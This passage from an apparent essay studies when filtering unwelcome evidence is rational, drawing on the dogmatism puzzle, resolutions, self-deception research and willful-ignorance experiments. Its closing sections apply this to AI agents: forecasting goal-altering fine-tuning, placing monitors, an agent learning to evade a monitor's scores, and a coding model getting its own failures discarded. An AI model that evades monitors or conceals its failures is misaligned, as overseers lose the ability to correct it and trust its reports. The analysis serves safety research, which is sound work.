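2. If the book is on your desk, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, because it is evidence against something true.
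3. You know whatever you competently deduce from things you know. So you know that any evidence against the book's being on your desk is misleading.
4. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading.

So if a colleague tells you that she has just checked your desk and the book isn't there, you should ignore her.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that seemed to justify ignoring it. Suppose that knowing something takes a credence of at least 0.95, and that yours is 0.96. Your colleague would report an empty desk with probability 0.9 if the book were gone and 0.02 if it were there (she might overlook it). Once she makes that report, your credence should drop to

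(0.96 × 0.02) / (0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.9) ≈ 0.35.

Once you have her report, you no longer know that the book is on your desk. You therefore don't know that the report is misleading, so you have no right to dismiss it.

### Taking precautions

Kripke saw that this reply doesn't fully solve the puzzle. Before your colleague speaks, you still know where the book is, so you can deduce that any contrary report would mislead you. Why not resolve now to ignore such reports, take a pill that stops you from changing your mind, avoid your colleagues, or hire what Beddor calls an epistemic bodyguard to keep unwelcome evidence away?

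Beddor answers the first suggestion with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight. Many philosophers conclude that you can't rationally form the intention. Beddor concludes more generally that it is irrational to intend to do something if you can foresee that doing it will be irrational. Harman has shown that ignoring your colleague's report would be irrational once you had heard it, so by this principle it is irrational to intend to ignore it.

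Avoiding your colleagues is harder to rule out, because it isn't irrational to keep your belief if you never hear the report. Beddor relies on Good's theorem and on a version of it by Graham Oddie that replaces utility with accuracy. A credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. With a credence of 0.96, you expect a score of 0.96 × 0.04² + 0.04 × 0.96² ≈ 0.038. If you ask your colleague and conditionalise on what she says, you expect a score of about 0.017, so you should expect asking to make you more accurate.

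Beddor accepts that avoiding information is sometimes rational. If you know you trust BuzzFeed too much, you have good reason not to read it. People who give extra weight to the worst outcome may also have good reason to avoid some information, if that attitude to risk is rational.

This solution treats knowledge as compatible with a small chance of error. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) argues that we can solve the puzzle without that assumption. Suppose you pick up a suitcase that feels like 15 kg, and you believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. Someone offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatist would reason that asking can't help and might hurt, because if the answer is no, you will still believe that it weighs less than 18 kg, and if the answer is yes, you will have to give up that true belief.

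Salow replies by comparing the two options only where they lead to different results, which is when the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. You believe that it weighs less than 18 kg, but you don't believe that it would still weigh less than 18 kg if it turned out to weigh more than 17.5 kg. So you have no reason to think that keeping your belief would be better in the only case where asking matters. Similarly, if your colleague reports an empty desk, there is a 65% chance that the book is gone, but the dogmatist judges that report from the standpoint of someone who hasn't heard it.

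Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that knowing something puts you in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. Elena, a student, knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She is also aware that a reliable friend could tell her it had been cancelled, and that she couldn't reasonably dismiss this. That awareness undermines any general belief that contrary evidence would be misleading, but not her knowledge of the exam.

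Simpson allows that people can sometimes know in advance that contrary evidence would be misleading. As a moral example, he says he has resolved to ignore any evidence that Black people are inherently criminal. He also thinks that someone who has studied climate science closely can dismiss flimsy testimony from oil executives. In the climate case, the person has grounds for thinking this kind of testimony is worthless, which is much more than being sure of the conclusion.

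### Arguments about values

If values can be true or false, the puzzle and the replies to it apply to them unchanged. For example, if the clinic's agent is right that health is good for its own sake, then the earlier argument that only happiness is good is misleading. But the agent can't use this to justify ignoring the argument, just as you can't use the same reasoning to justify ignoring your colleague. It has reason to listen, as long as it can judge the argument well.

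That proviso is harder to satisfy for ethics than for books on desks. You can look at the desk, and over the years you learn how reliable your colleague is. An agent has no similar way to check how often clever moral arguments have led it astray. If it has reason to think that they often do, it is in a similar position to the BuzzFeed reader and may be right to avoid such arguments. But an agent that doubts its own judgement in this way should probably also be less confident that it chose its present values well.

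If values can't be true or false, an argument against them can't be misleading in the sense the puzzle requires, because it can't lead the agent away from the truth. Nor can the agent justify ignoring the argument by being confident that its values are correct. It can still have a reason to avoid the argument if it expects that changing its goals would make it do worse by its present ones. Neither Good's theorem nor Oddie's version of it counts against this reason, because Good's doesn't apply when the goal itself may change and Oddie's covers only the accuracy of beliefs.

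Most arguments about values also make factual claims. Someone might tell the clinic's agent that most patients would rather be left alone than kept healthy, that what people want matters more than their health, and that the agent should therefore stop pursuing their health. The first claim is factual, so the agent should believe it as far as the evidence supports it. The second is about value, and if such claims can't be true or false, the agent can understand it and decline to adopt it without believing anything against its evidence. An agent that refuses to hear the argument at all misses important information about what its patients want.

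### Refusing to reconsider

Peirce's friend also worried that Peirce, who was no expert in economics, might easily fall for a bad argument. Richard Holton's work on resolutions suggests when a worry like this can justify refusing to think again. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention meant, among other things, to defeat contrary inclinations you fear you may develop. A smoker who resolves to quit knows that each cigarette will look harmless when offered, since a single one does little damage and gives great pleasure. For Holton, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat.

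Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's remark that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement". A smoker, for example, may light up while sincerely thinking that this cigarette is fine. Someone who expects their judgement to shift in this way has a reason not to reopen the question, because they would reach a worse conclusion than the one they already have.

This seems to clash with the lesson of the toxin puzzle, since the smoker intends to do something they expect to judge unreasonable if they think about it again. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two principles. The weaker forbids forming an intention that you believe you should reconsider and revise when the time comes. The stronger forbids forming an intention that you believe you should revise if you reconsidered it. A resolution to quit smoking can violate the stronger principle and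 still satisfy the weaker one, as long as the smoker can reasonably avoid reconsidering. A resolution to ignore a colleague's report can't be defended this way, because once you have heard the report, your credence ought to change whether or not you reopen the question.

*We don't torture* (Holton, 2017) also applies resolutions to moral values. Holton observes that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both announced "We don't torture", but that Bush meant it as a statement of fact and Obama as one of resolve. He argues that moral resolutions help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. An interrogator who has resolved never to torture doesn't have to work out what is wrong with each new argument for an exception.

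The clinic's agent could likewise resolve not to reconsider its goal while working on the bills, when one unnecessary visit would look harmless and pay well. It could instead review its goal at the end of the year, when no payment depends on the result. This rule protects the goal by limiting when the agent deliberates about it, so the agent can still read every billing report.

This defence has limits. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and then becomes desperately thirsty, would be stubborn to persist. Holton also says that it isn't weak-willed to give up a resolution because you have become convinced that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desires you were trying to resist. An agent can mistake a rationalisation for a discovery, so it needs some sign of corrupted judgement other than the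 fact that its judgement has changed, such as fatigue, time pressure or a financial stake in the answer. An agent whose only evidence that an argument has corrupted it is that the argument was convincing is in the same position as the dogmatist.

A resolution may also give way to the temptation it is meant to resist. On Holton's view, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to reconsider the first. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first, and *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that any further reasons for holding firm will be too weak when temptation makes the reasons for giving in vivid. Bales and Handfield (2021) see a threat to the authority of resolutions as well as to their strength. Once your desires and judgement have shifted, what looks rational in light of them looks irrational in light of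 your resolution.

A resolution not to reconsider one's values also doesn't prevent goal changes that happen without deliberation, such as those that training on insecure code seems to cause, because the agent never reaches a point where it could refuse.

### Looking harder for flaws

An agent can listen to an unwelcome argument and look harder than usual for mistakes, rather than refuse to hear it. Kelly thinks this can be perfectly reasonable. He imagines Socrates trying to convince his friend Cebes that people have immortal souls. In one version, Cebes decides that the argument must contain a flaw because he thinks its conclusion is false, and he doesn't look for the flaw. In the other, the same suspicion makes him study the argument until he finds a subtle equivocation. He wouldn't have found it if he had been neutral, but it is a real flaw, and anyone who found it would have equally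 good grounds for rejecting the argument.

Dogmatism and careful scrutiny affect an agent's beliefs differently over time. A dogmatist who consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree will end up agreeing with whichever one the dogmatist heard first. This seems unreasonable, because the total evidence is the same in either order. Careful scrutiny can also make the order matter, since people think up more alternative explanations for evidence that surprises them. But Kelly points out that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations you know about. Two people who have seen the same data but thought of different explanations don't have the same evidence in the broad sense, so each may reasonably believe something different.

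However, an agent also filters its evidence when it checks some arguments more carefully than others. Suppose the clinic's agent reads ten arguments for its goal and ten against, and four in each group contain a hidden flaw. It checks the ten opposing arguments, finds all four flaws, and accepts the supporting ones unchecked. It now counts ten good arguments for its goal and six against, even though it was right about every argument it rejected.

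Kelly holds that a person who is blamelessly unaware of this tendency can reasonably trust the result. But anyone who knows about the tendency should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. The clinic's agent could check the supporting arguments, or it could estimate that about four of them are also flawed and conclude that the two sides are even.

### Rejecting what doesn't fit

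An agent may also reject evidence simply because it fits badly with its other beliefs. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, describe one case where this helped physicists and another where it misled them. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Many physicists suspected an error because the result contradicted relativity, and investigators eventually traced the result to a faulty cable connection. But Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the electron's charge was slightly off because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air, and for decades physicists played down better measurements that disagreed with his.

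To find out when such a filter helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents learning about a small world with four possible events: it is cloudy, it rains, the sprinkler is on, and the grass is wet. The agents know which events influence which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds, an agent gets 100 observations and re-estimates the probabilities. An ordinary agent always adopts the new estimates. A filtering agent first finds the most probable state of the world under its new estimates and checks how well the parts of that state hang together. One of the three measures of coherence in the study is

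P(A₁, …, Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)),

which compares how often the parts occur together with how often they would if they were independent. By the true probabilities, the most likely state is clouds, rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, and its coherence is about 2.9. If the new estimates would lower the coherence of the agent's most probable state, the agent rejects the whole batch of observations and keeps its old beliefs.

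Some agents received observations with random errors. Others received some observations from a biased source, as if a sprinkler company were playing down the effect of rain on grass. The table shows how much closer to the truth the filtering agents' beliefs ended up than the ordinary agents' beliefs. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Negative numbers mean the filter made beliefs less accurate.

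| Faulty evidence | Starting beliefs within 0.05 of the truth | Starting beliefs within 0.4 of the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% random errors | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 5% random errors | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% from a biased source | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 5% from a biased source | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The filter helped most when errors were common and random and the agent started out nearly right. Random errors weaken the connections between events, so they tend to lower coherence and trigger the filter. Against a biased source, the filter almost always did harm, but the harm was much smaller than the filter's benefit in the best case. In one run, the filtering agent moved away from the truth while an ordinary agent in the same conditions approached it. The pattern for random errors held when Trpin and Justin extended the simulation to 500 rounds and when they used a larger world with eight events.

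The ordinary agents are a weak baseline because they treat every observation as accurate, even when 30% of the values are wrong. An agent that knew the error rate could correct for it and wouldn't need to throw away whole batches. Much of the filter's advantage under heavy noise also comes from preserving starting beliefs that the experimenters had set close to the truth.

An agent that rejects arguments because they don't fit its values is betting that its values started out in a similarly good position, and that bad arguments are more like random errors than like the sprinkler company's data. The second bet looks poor for the clinic's agent, because many of the arguments for caring about revenue will come from people who gain if the agent cares about it.

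## When does protecting a commitment turn into self-deception in people?

A doctor at the clinic has spent ten years building a programme of home visits and is committed to it. She then receives an audit of the programme. If she leaves it unread and admits that she doesn't know whether the visits work, she is ignorant but not self-deceived. If she reads it, decides that the auditors picked the wrong patients, and a year later remembers the result as mixed, she may well believe in the visits against her own evidence. Experimenters have observed people avoiding, discounting and forgetting unwelcome information in much this way, but they know far less about whether avoiding it leads people to discount and forget it.

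### Two kinds of goal

The doctor might want to know whether the visits work, or she might want to find that they do. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) calls the first an accuracy goal and the second a directional goal. Most writers use the term "motivated reasoning" only for the second.

An accuracy goal usually makes people more careful. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda reviews, Philip Tetlock told some participants before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others. These participants were less swayed by whichever evidence they read first than participants who were never told. Those told after reading the evidence, but before deciding, were no less biased than those never told. So if the doctor skims the audit defensively, resolving afterwards to be fair may come too late.

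Trying to be accurate can also make people less accurate if they apply a bad method more thoroughly. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were more likely to let irrelevant details influence those predictions.

Kunda argues that people with a directional goal reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules, and combine these into new theories. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and work out why their personality suits academic life. People who can't find enough support accept the unwelcome conclusion.

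This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the person who wants the conclusion also chooses the evidence for it. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". People don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. The doctor could defend her criticism of the auditors' sample to any colleague, but she may not realise that she would never have checked the sample if the visits had come out well.

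### Self-deception without a plan

Philosophers have often modelled self-deception on lying to someone else, which makes it look impossible. A liar knows the truth and gets the victim to believe something false. The static puzzle is that one person playing both parts must believe a claim and its opposite at once. The dynamic puzzle is how anyone could carry out the deception, since a liar succeeds by hiding the plan from the victim, and you can hardly hide a plan from yourself while following it.

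In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) answers both puzzles by rejecting the view that self-deception works like deceiving another person. He argues that in ordinary cases, wanting something to be true biases how a person handles the evidence, and this leads to a false belief. The person doesn't have to believe the truth first or intend to deceive anyone.

Mele illustrates this with an experiment Kunda published in 1987. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article warning that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease associated, in its advanced stages, with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the link than women who consumed little. Among the men, the difference between heavy and light users was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the article described a milder danger, women who were heavy users were as convinced as those who were light users.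 The women under threat may have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully. Neither explanation requires them to have been convinced at first and then talked themselves out of it.

He describes four ways in which a desire can bias someone's handling of evidence. An author whose paper has been rejected decides that the referees misunderstood it, though their criticisms are sound. A student whose classmate refuses to date him takes her refusal as playing hard to get. A wife's attention drifts whenever she starts to consider whether her husband is having an affair. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her views searches the texts for passages that suggest he did and misses obvious evidence that he didn't.

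Mele then gives four conditions that together are enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant data in a way that is biased by motivation.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than by some freak route.
4. The person's evidence at the time supports the opposite belief more strongly.

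Mele doesn't think the fourth condition is necessary. He would call the historian self-deceived even if she had gathered her evidence so selectively that it favoured her view of Plato. On the narrower definition, which requires a belief against one's own evidence, she would only be miscalibrated, like the clinic's agent that discarded the records of patients in debt and forgot about them.

Some psychologists claim to have shown that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in cold water until they couldn't bear it. They then told some that a healthy heart goes with a higher tolerance for the cold, told others that it goes with a lower one, and repeated the test. Many people tried to shift their tolerance in the healthy direction, and most denied having tried. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied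 it believed they hadn't tried but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele replies that the second belief explains nothing, because wanting a healthy heart and believing that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one were enough to make people act as they did.

A more serious objection, which Mele attributes to William Talbott, is that people bias their thinking on some occasions and not on others that look very similar. Before submitting the paper, the author who now blames the referees presumably wanted just as much to believe that it was ready, yet kept revising it for another week. Talbott thinks that only a hidden decision to deceive oneself can explain the difference. But the author may have been more afraid of submitting a weak paper than of blaming the referees unfairly, because the first mistake would do the author much more harm. If that is right, people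 are most at risk of deceiving themselves when being wrong has few consequences for them. The doctor is in this position if the patients bear the cost of useless visits.

People can also deceive themselves deliberately. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, expecting to have forgotten the lie by the time he rereads it. The plan works only because he forgets it. By contrast, Scott-Kakures (2021) argues in *Self-Deceptive Inquiry* that typical self-deceivers are honestly trying to settle a question that threatens their picture of the world, and undermine their own efforts without realising it.

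### Declining to look

Leaving an audit unread is the simplest filter, and economists have a standard laboratory version of it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang had one participant, the "dictator", choose between two options that also determined how much a stranger received. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, sets out the payoffs:

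| | Dictator gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. Other dictators knew only that conflict and agreement were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which it was for free. Of these, 44% didn't click, and 86% of that group took the $6. Of those who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25% took it.

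Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind design. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from similar experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of people avoided information that was easy to get. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

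It is harder to say why people don't click. Dana, Weber and Kuang thought that many of them only want to appear fair and use ignorance as an excuse. Spiekermann mentions that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Others may not be paying attention. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that small details made a large difference. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance became much less common when people had to choose actively whether to look, and less common still when they saw the information unless they opted out. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, since people readily click when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse.

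A few people seem to avoid the information for the opposite reason. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which some participants chose not to learn the payoffs in order to commit themselves to the generous option. This fully counts as a protective filter, because they kept their commitment by refusing to find out what it would cost. This behavior was rare and often disappeared when the experimenters made small changes to the framing or the incentives.

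These percentages don't show self-deception, because the main results record what people chose, not what they believed about the stranger afterwards. A dictator who doesn't click and thinks the two cases are equally likely has the right credence. Self-deception would begin if the dictator took the $6 and came to believe, without evidence, that the stranger had probably done well too.

Avoiding the information may still be wrong. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find out easily available facts, mainly on the moral and practical grounds that knowing them leads to better outcomes. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, goes further and treats failing to take up easily available evidence as a malfunction in how a person forms beliefs. By that standard, the doctor makes an epistemic error when she puts the audit in a drawer, even if her credences are calibrated.

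### Trusting the news you want to hear

The doctor's motives may play no part in her decision if she reads the audit and rejects it. She has seen ten years of home visits, and someone with that much evidence in favour should doubt a single report against. Critics of research on motivated reasoning have made this argument since the 1970s. Kunda recounts their claim that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a version of the objection against studies of political reasoning. People who want a claim to be true usually also think it more likely than others do, so a difference in how two groups respond to evidence may reflect their prior beliefs.

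Suppose a news source is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, and it reports that crime has risen. One reader is 80% sure that crime fell. For this reader, the report has a 0.2 probability if the source is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so the credence that the source is right should be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

A second reader, who is 80% sure that crime rose, should reach 0.8 by the same calculation. The two readers disagree sharply about the source, though neither has reasoned badly. An experimenter who assumed that each was defending a political party would be wrong.

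Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The source was either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and they had to estimate the probability that it was True News. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, both 0.2 and 0.8 in the calculation above become 0.5, and an unbiased reasoner learns nothing about the source from the message.

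The participants still drew conclusions from it. They thought messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other side. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. People trusted welcome messages more than messages on neutral topics, and unwelcome messages less. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and preregistered hypotheses, and got the same main results.

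Thaler describes the bias as an extra term in Bayes's rule. If T is the claim that the source is True News, F the claim that it is Fake News, and x the message, then

log-odds of T after x = log-odds of T before x + log[ P(x | T) / P(x | F) ] + φ × (m(T, x) − m(F, x)),

where m measures how much the person would like each possibility to be true and φ is how susceptible they are to such wishes. An unbiased reasoner has φ = 0. In this experiment the middle term is also 0, so any change in belief must come from the last one. For someone who starts at 50%, a last term of 0.18 for a welcome message and −0.18 for an unwelcome one would be enough to produce the 9-point gap. This is about as much as a Bayesian would learn from evidence that was only 1.2 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the effect of any single message is modest.

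A modest bias could still do harm if repeated many times. People in the experiment trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. Thaler's explanation is that past wishful thinking had already pushed their estimates in the direction they liked, so the true message tended to be unwelcome and the false one pushed further in that direction. Half of the participants could revise their estimates afterwards, and these people were more likely to follow messages that favoured their party. Participants also seemed unaware of the problem, since their willingness to pay for messages showed that they thought them informative but gave no sign that they expected to misread the political ones.

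The design rules out the main alternative explanation, which is prior beliefs about the topic. A few others remain, such as participants misunderstanding what a median is, but Thaler found similar effects among people whose answers showed no sign of that confusion. The participants were online workers who mostly preferred the Democratic Party, so the gap may be larger or smaller among Americans generally.

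Another way to answer the objection is to measure people's prior beliefs and give them evidence of known reliability, so that the experimenter can calculate what an unbiased reasoner would conclude. *Managing Self-Confidence*, by Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, did this with 656 students who received noisy feedback on their rank in an IQ test. The students gave roughly the right weight to their prior beliefs but too much weight to good news compared with bad. Among other experiments with informative feedback, Thaler lists three that found this asymmetry and five that didn't. He suspects that the effect is hard to detect in such experiments because people change their minds too little after any news.

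### Does reasoning ability help?

Kunda's account suggests that skilled reasoners might be at greater risk of self-deception, because they can argue convincingly for more conclusions. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that goals can unconsciously steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes reason this way.

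Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but this is easy to miss because 223 is the largest number in the table. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see it. In another version, the same figures described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Partisans were then more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by an estimated 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

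The numeracy part of this famous result looks doubtful. When Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the test on a large probability sample of Americans in 2023, they found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Numerical skill probably doesn't protect people from this bias, but it's much less certain that it makes the bias worse.

Prior beliefs could also explain the difference between partisans. Someone who expects gun bans to work may check the arithmetic when the table seems to show that the bans don't work, but accept their first impression when it seems to show that the bans do. This is the uneven scrutiny that Kelly discussed, and surprise is enough to produce it, whether or not the person cares about the answer.

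### Forgetting bad news

Even if the doctor accepts the audit at first, it may not affect her beliefs for long. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on their performance in an intelligence test and compared their beliefs soon afterwards with their beliefs a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect, but the effect of bad feedback faded, and people also recalled bad feedback less well. Paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

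An experiment that measured beliefs only on the day people got the bad news would have missed this effect. They reacted to the news that day, so they would have looked honest, and most studies of discounting don't measure beliefs again later. The effect also means that someone can accept evidence in good faith and still end up with the belief they would have had if they had ignored it.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They studied managers who competed repeatedly for large bonuses and learned how they had ranked each time. The managers were overconfident about their next result and remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with one bias tended to have the other. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who fully allow for their own forgetting are right on average, so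 these managers seem to have allowed for it too little or not at all. Because the link between the biases is a correlation, the managers' overconfidence may also have distorted their memories, or each bias may have reinforced the other.

### From one step to the next

None of these studies follows the same people from deliberately refusing information to holding a false belief against their evidence. The idea that people drift from one to the other is inferred from separate experiments. The dictators who didn't click, the partisans who trusted Fake News and the managers who misremembered their rankings were different people with different things at stake.

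A few experiments connect two of the steps. In *Protecting the ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022) let people choose what kind of feedback they would get about their rank in an IQ test. People tended to choose feedback that made bad news less conspicuous, and when they received such news, they changed their beliefs too little. This pattern didn't appear when the feedback concerned a random number. So the same people softened the information and then discounted it, but they didn't refuse it, and the experiment was too short to show whether the belief lasted.

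In an experiment that Spiekermann describes, James Konow studied how a selfish choice changes people's judgement of what is fair. Participants stuffed ten envelopes each. The dictators, who would later divide the joint earnings, earned 55 to 75 cents per envelope and their partners 25 to 45 cents. Everyone knew the difference was arbitrary. The dictators kept 59% of the joint earnings on average. They then divided money between two strangers who had been paid at the same unequal rates. Although they had nothing to gain, on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. A control group that had never divided money for themselves split it equally. After setting aside people whose choices didn't fit the theory, Konow found the bias in 39% of the dictators.

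The dictators may have justified their own share to themselves and then applied the justification to others. This is more likely than a difference in prior beliefs, because the control group started with the same information about the envelopes and had no reason to hold different views about fairness. Spiekermann concedes, though, that the dictators may have sided with the stranger who resembled them. If the first explanation is right, people who distort a value to excuse a single choice may go on to apply the distorted version where they have nothing to gain. A filter on incoming facts would not have prevented this, since the dictators already knew everything relevant.

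Avoidance can also preserve a false belief that a person has no wish to hold. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time. People who get a bad meal on their first visit never return and conclude that it is always bad, while the rest keep going and learn the true rate. The average estimate is then 25% instead of 50%, even though everyone's experience was real. *The road not taken* (2026) tested whether this kind of selective sampling leaves people with inaccurate impressions. It found signs of a lasting bias when the outcomes were unpleasant, both in what people did and in the probabilities they stated, but not when the outcomes were pleasant. This study comes closest to following the same people from avoidance to error, but they were avoiding bad outcomes, not protecting a belief or a value, so their error isn't self-deception.

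To test directly for the drift into self-deception, experimenters would need to randomly assign people to two groups, one that must see information that threatens a commitment and one that can avoid it. They would then need to ask both groups what they believe about the facts, because someone who avoids the information and remains unsure has not deceived themselves. They would also need to ask again months later, because people who accept bad news at first may later stop believing it.

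## Can a filter spot a goal-altering update without being altered by it?

A protective filter has to determine how an update would affect the agent's goals, but the surest way to find out is for the agent to learn the update, which could alter those goals. This problem resembles the puzzle of how self-deceivers could hide a plan from themselves while carrying it out. How serious it is depends on how the update would change the goals.

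Suppose someone sends the clinic's agent an essay arguing that only happiness is good. To predict whether the essay would change its mind, the agent has to follow the argument and see whether it is convinced, and by then its goals may already have changed. By contrast, a language model can read insecure code in its prompt without any change to its weights, so reading the code is fairly safe. But reading it may not help much, because the danger is what training on the code would do to the weights.

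Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether models can predict such effects. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training examples and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asked whether fine-tuning a model on one of the sets would make one kind of behaviour clearly more common. A forecaster's score was the chance that it ranked a case where the behaviour became clearly more common above a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448. These models were fairly weak, and stronger ones that answered the same questions about them scored only 0.48 to 0.65, so the result doesn't show that a model is especially bad at predicting itself.

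*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning made models far better at predicting their own behaviour, but also changed that behaviour. Teaching the clinic's agent to recognise changes in its goals might likewise change its goals.

### Where to put the filter

The filter could be part of the learner, a separate component that doesn't learn, or an outside party such as the developer.

| Place | What it can see | Does it drift with the learner? | Does it go out of date? |
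| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the learner | The update and everything the learner knows, but little of what training does to its weights | Yes | No |
| In a frozen copy or separate program | The update and whatever the learner passes on | No | Yes, as the learner's concepts change |
| With an outside party | Training data, weights and test results, but not always what they mean | No, unless it relies on the learner's advice | Only if it stops studying the learner |

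A filter inside the learner judges each update by whatever the learner wants at the time. Suppose the clinic's agent rejects any update that would move more than a hundredth of its concern from health to billing. After 100 evenings, it could care only about billing without breaking its rule. A copy frozen on the first day could prevent this by comparing each new version of the agent with the original.

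A frozen copy can also take risks that the learner can't. Someone could give the essay on happiness to a copy, see what it does and then delete the copy. They could test it by giving it the same decisions before and after it reads the essay, such as whether to book a visit when a phone call would do. Just asking the copy whether the essay is harmless wouldn't be enough, because a copy convinced by the essay might well say yes.

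A frozen copy stops understanding the learner as the learner's beliefs change. If de Blanc's agent had a copy that still believed in a corridor with four places, the copy couldn't tell whether the learner had translated its goal sensibly or replaced it. Updating the copy from the learner would solve this, but would also bring in any drift that had already happened.

The copy also has to stay separate from the learner. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that letting an agent see and learn from a monitor's scores of its outputs in effect trains it to get past the monitor. Similarly, Cursor's coding model learned to get its own failures discarded. But a monitor without access to the agent's memories has less information than the agent. The essay suggests holding back each update until the agent produces an output that the monitor approves, so that the agent never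 learns from rejected outputs.

Someone outside the agent can run slower and more thorough checks. A developer can train a copy on the new data, test it and discard it if its behaviour has changed for the worse. Developers who filter a model's original training data also judge that data from outside the model. However, training and testing a copy for every update takes a lot of compute, and the developer only finds the changes they thought to test for.

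Forecasts can reduce the work this takes. Chen and colleagues had one model search a set of 1,000 training examples for patterns that might corrupt another model. A second step scored how coherently the examples pushed towards a particular kind of bad behaviour and how broadly they pushed towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these scores with how often that behaviour had appeared after training in other cases and how prone the target model already was to it. This forecaster scored 0.801, even though the target models were stronger than any it had learned from.

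That is good enough to be useful, but the benefits of acting on the forecasts are less clear. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from a collection of ordinary conversations, the trained models usually did better on multiple-choice tests. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. The forecaster also reads the whole set of examples before training begins, whereas an agent that learns on the job gets its examples one at a time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker can use this to feed the agent harmful material in pieces that are hard to detect.

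### Predicting how far a fact will spread

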